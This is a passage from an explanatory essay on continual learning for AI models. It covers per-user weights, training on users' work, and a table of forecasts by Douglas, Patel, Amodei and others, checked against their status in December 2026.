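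Publishing the notes may also help. A reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that developers collect training text from the web, so a future model may have learned from documentation that someone publishes today. If a podcast publishes its transcripts, the next model might learn how to spell Katharyn, though the editor can't count on it.

Developers could also train frequent new releases on records of their users' successful work. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents but doesn't consider it continual learning. For the editor, this approach would have the same drawback as Cursor's updates, because the developer would be training one model on everybody's work.

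If models start learning from each user through their weights, changing provider will become harder. Patel compares it to firing an employee who has months of experience with the company and training a replacement. Separate weights for each user would also be expensive, because a provider saves computation by using the same weights to answer many people at once. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 has to generate more than 2,400 responses at a time to use its hardware fully, and that one person with a separate set of weights might use it 100 times less efficiently. A large company could generate enough work to use the hardware fully, but a podcast editor couldn't. A small adapter would avoid most of the extra cost, but it would have to be able to store what the user taught the model.

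### Checking the forecasts

Several people made predictions specific enough to check:

| Forecast | When | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted by Transformer: continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | By January 2026 | No public sign of it, with under four weeks left |
| Patel: a lab will probably release something in 2026 that it calls continual learning, with human-level learning perhaps 5 to 10 years further off | December 2025 | Partial versions exist |
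| Amodei, speaking to Patel: a "good chance" of solving it within a year or two | February 2026 | Open until February 2028 |
| Amodei, in the same interview: about even odds of an AI video editor as good as a person after six months on the job, within one to three years | February 2026 | Open until February 2029 |
| An author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replying to Patel: 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028 | June 2025 | Open |
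| Patel: even odds of the same by 2032 | June 2025 | Open |

Douglas's forecast looks wrong if "solved" has its ordinary meaning. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still keep a user's lessons as text, and in August 2026 Patel was writing about continual learning as a future development. The best agents made progress in the text games, and a defender of the forecast could call that satisfying enough, but those agents learned from instant, consistent scores rather than from an employer.

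Patel's forecast for 2026 is harder to judge because it depends partly on what a company calls its product. Anthropic's dreaming improves notes between sessions, and Cursor updates one shared model from live use. Both are early steps of the kind he expected, but neither gives a user their own model whose weights change in response to their corrections.

The gap between 2028 and 2032 comes from a disagreement about AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that AI programmers will speed up research so much that new ways of learning arrive years sooner. Patel finds it implausible that a system that can't learn as a child does could discover how to build one that can, given how long people have tried. But inventors don't need to have the abilities they give their inventions, since engineers who can't fly design aircraft. Researchers also disagree about how much remains to be discovered. In Sequoia Capital's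 *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He has co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, and he thinks language models are only about a quarter of intelligence.
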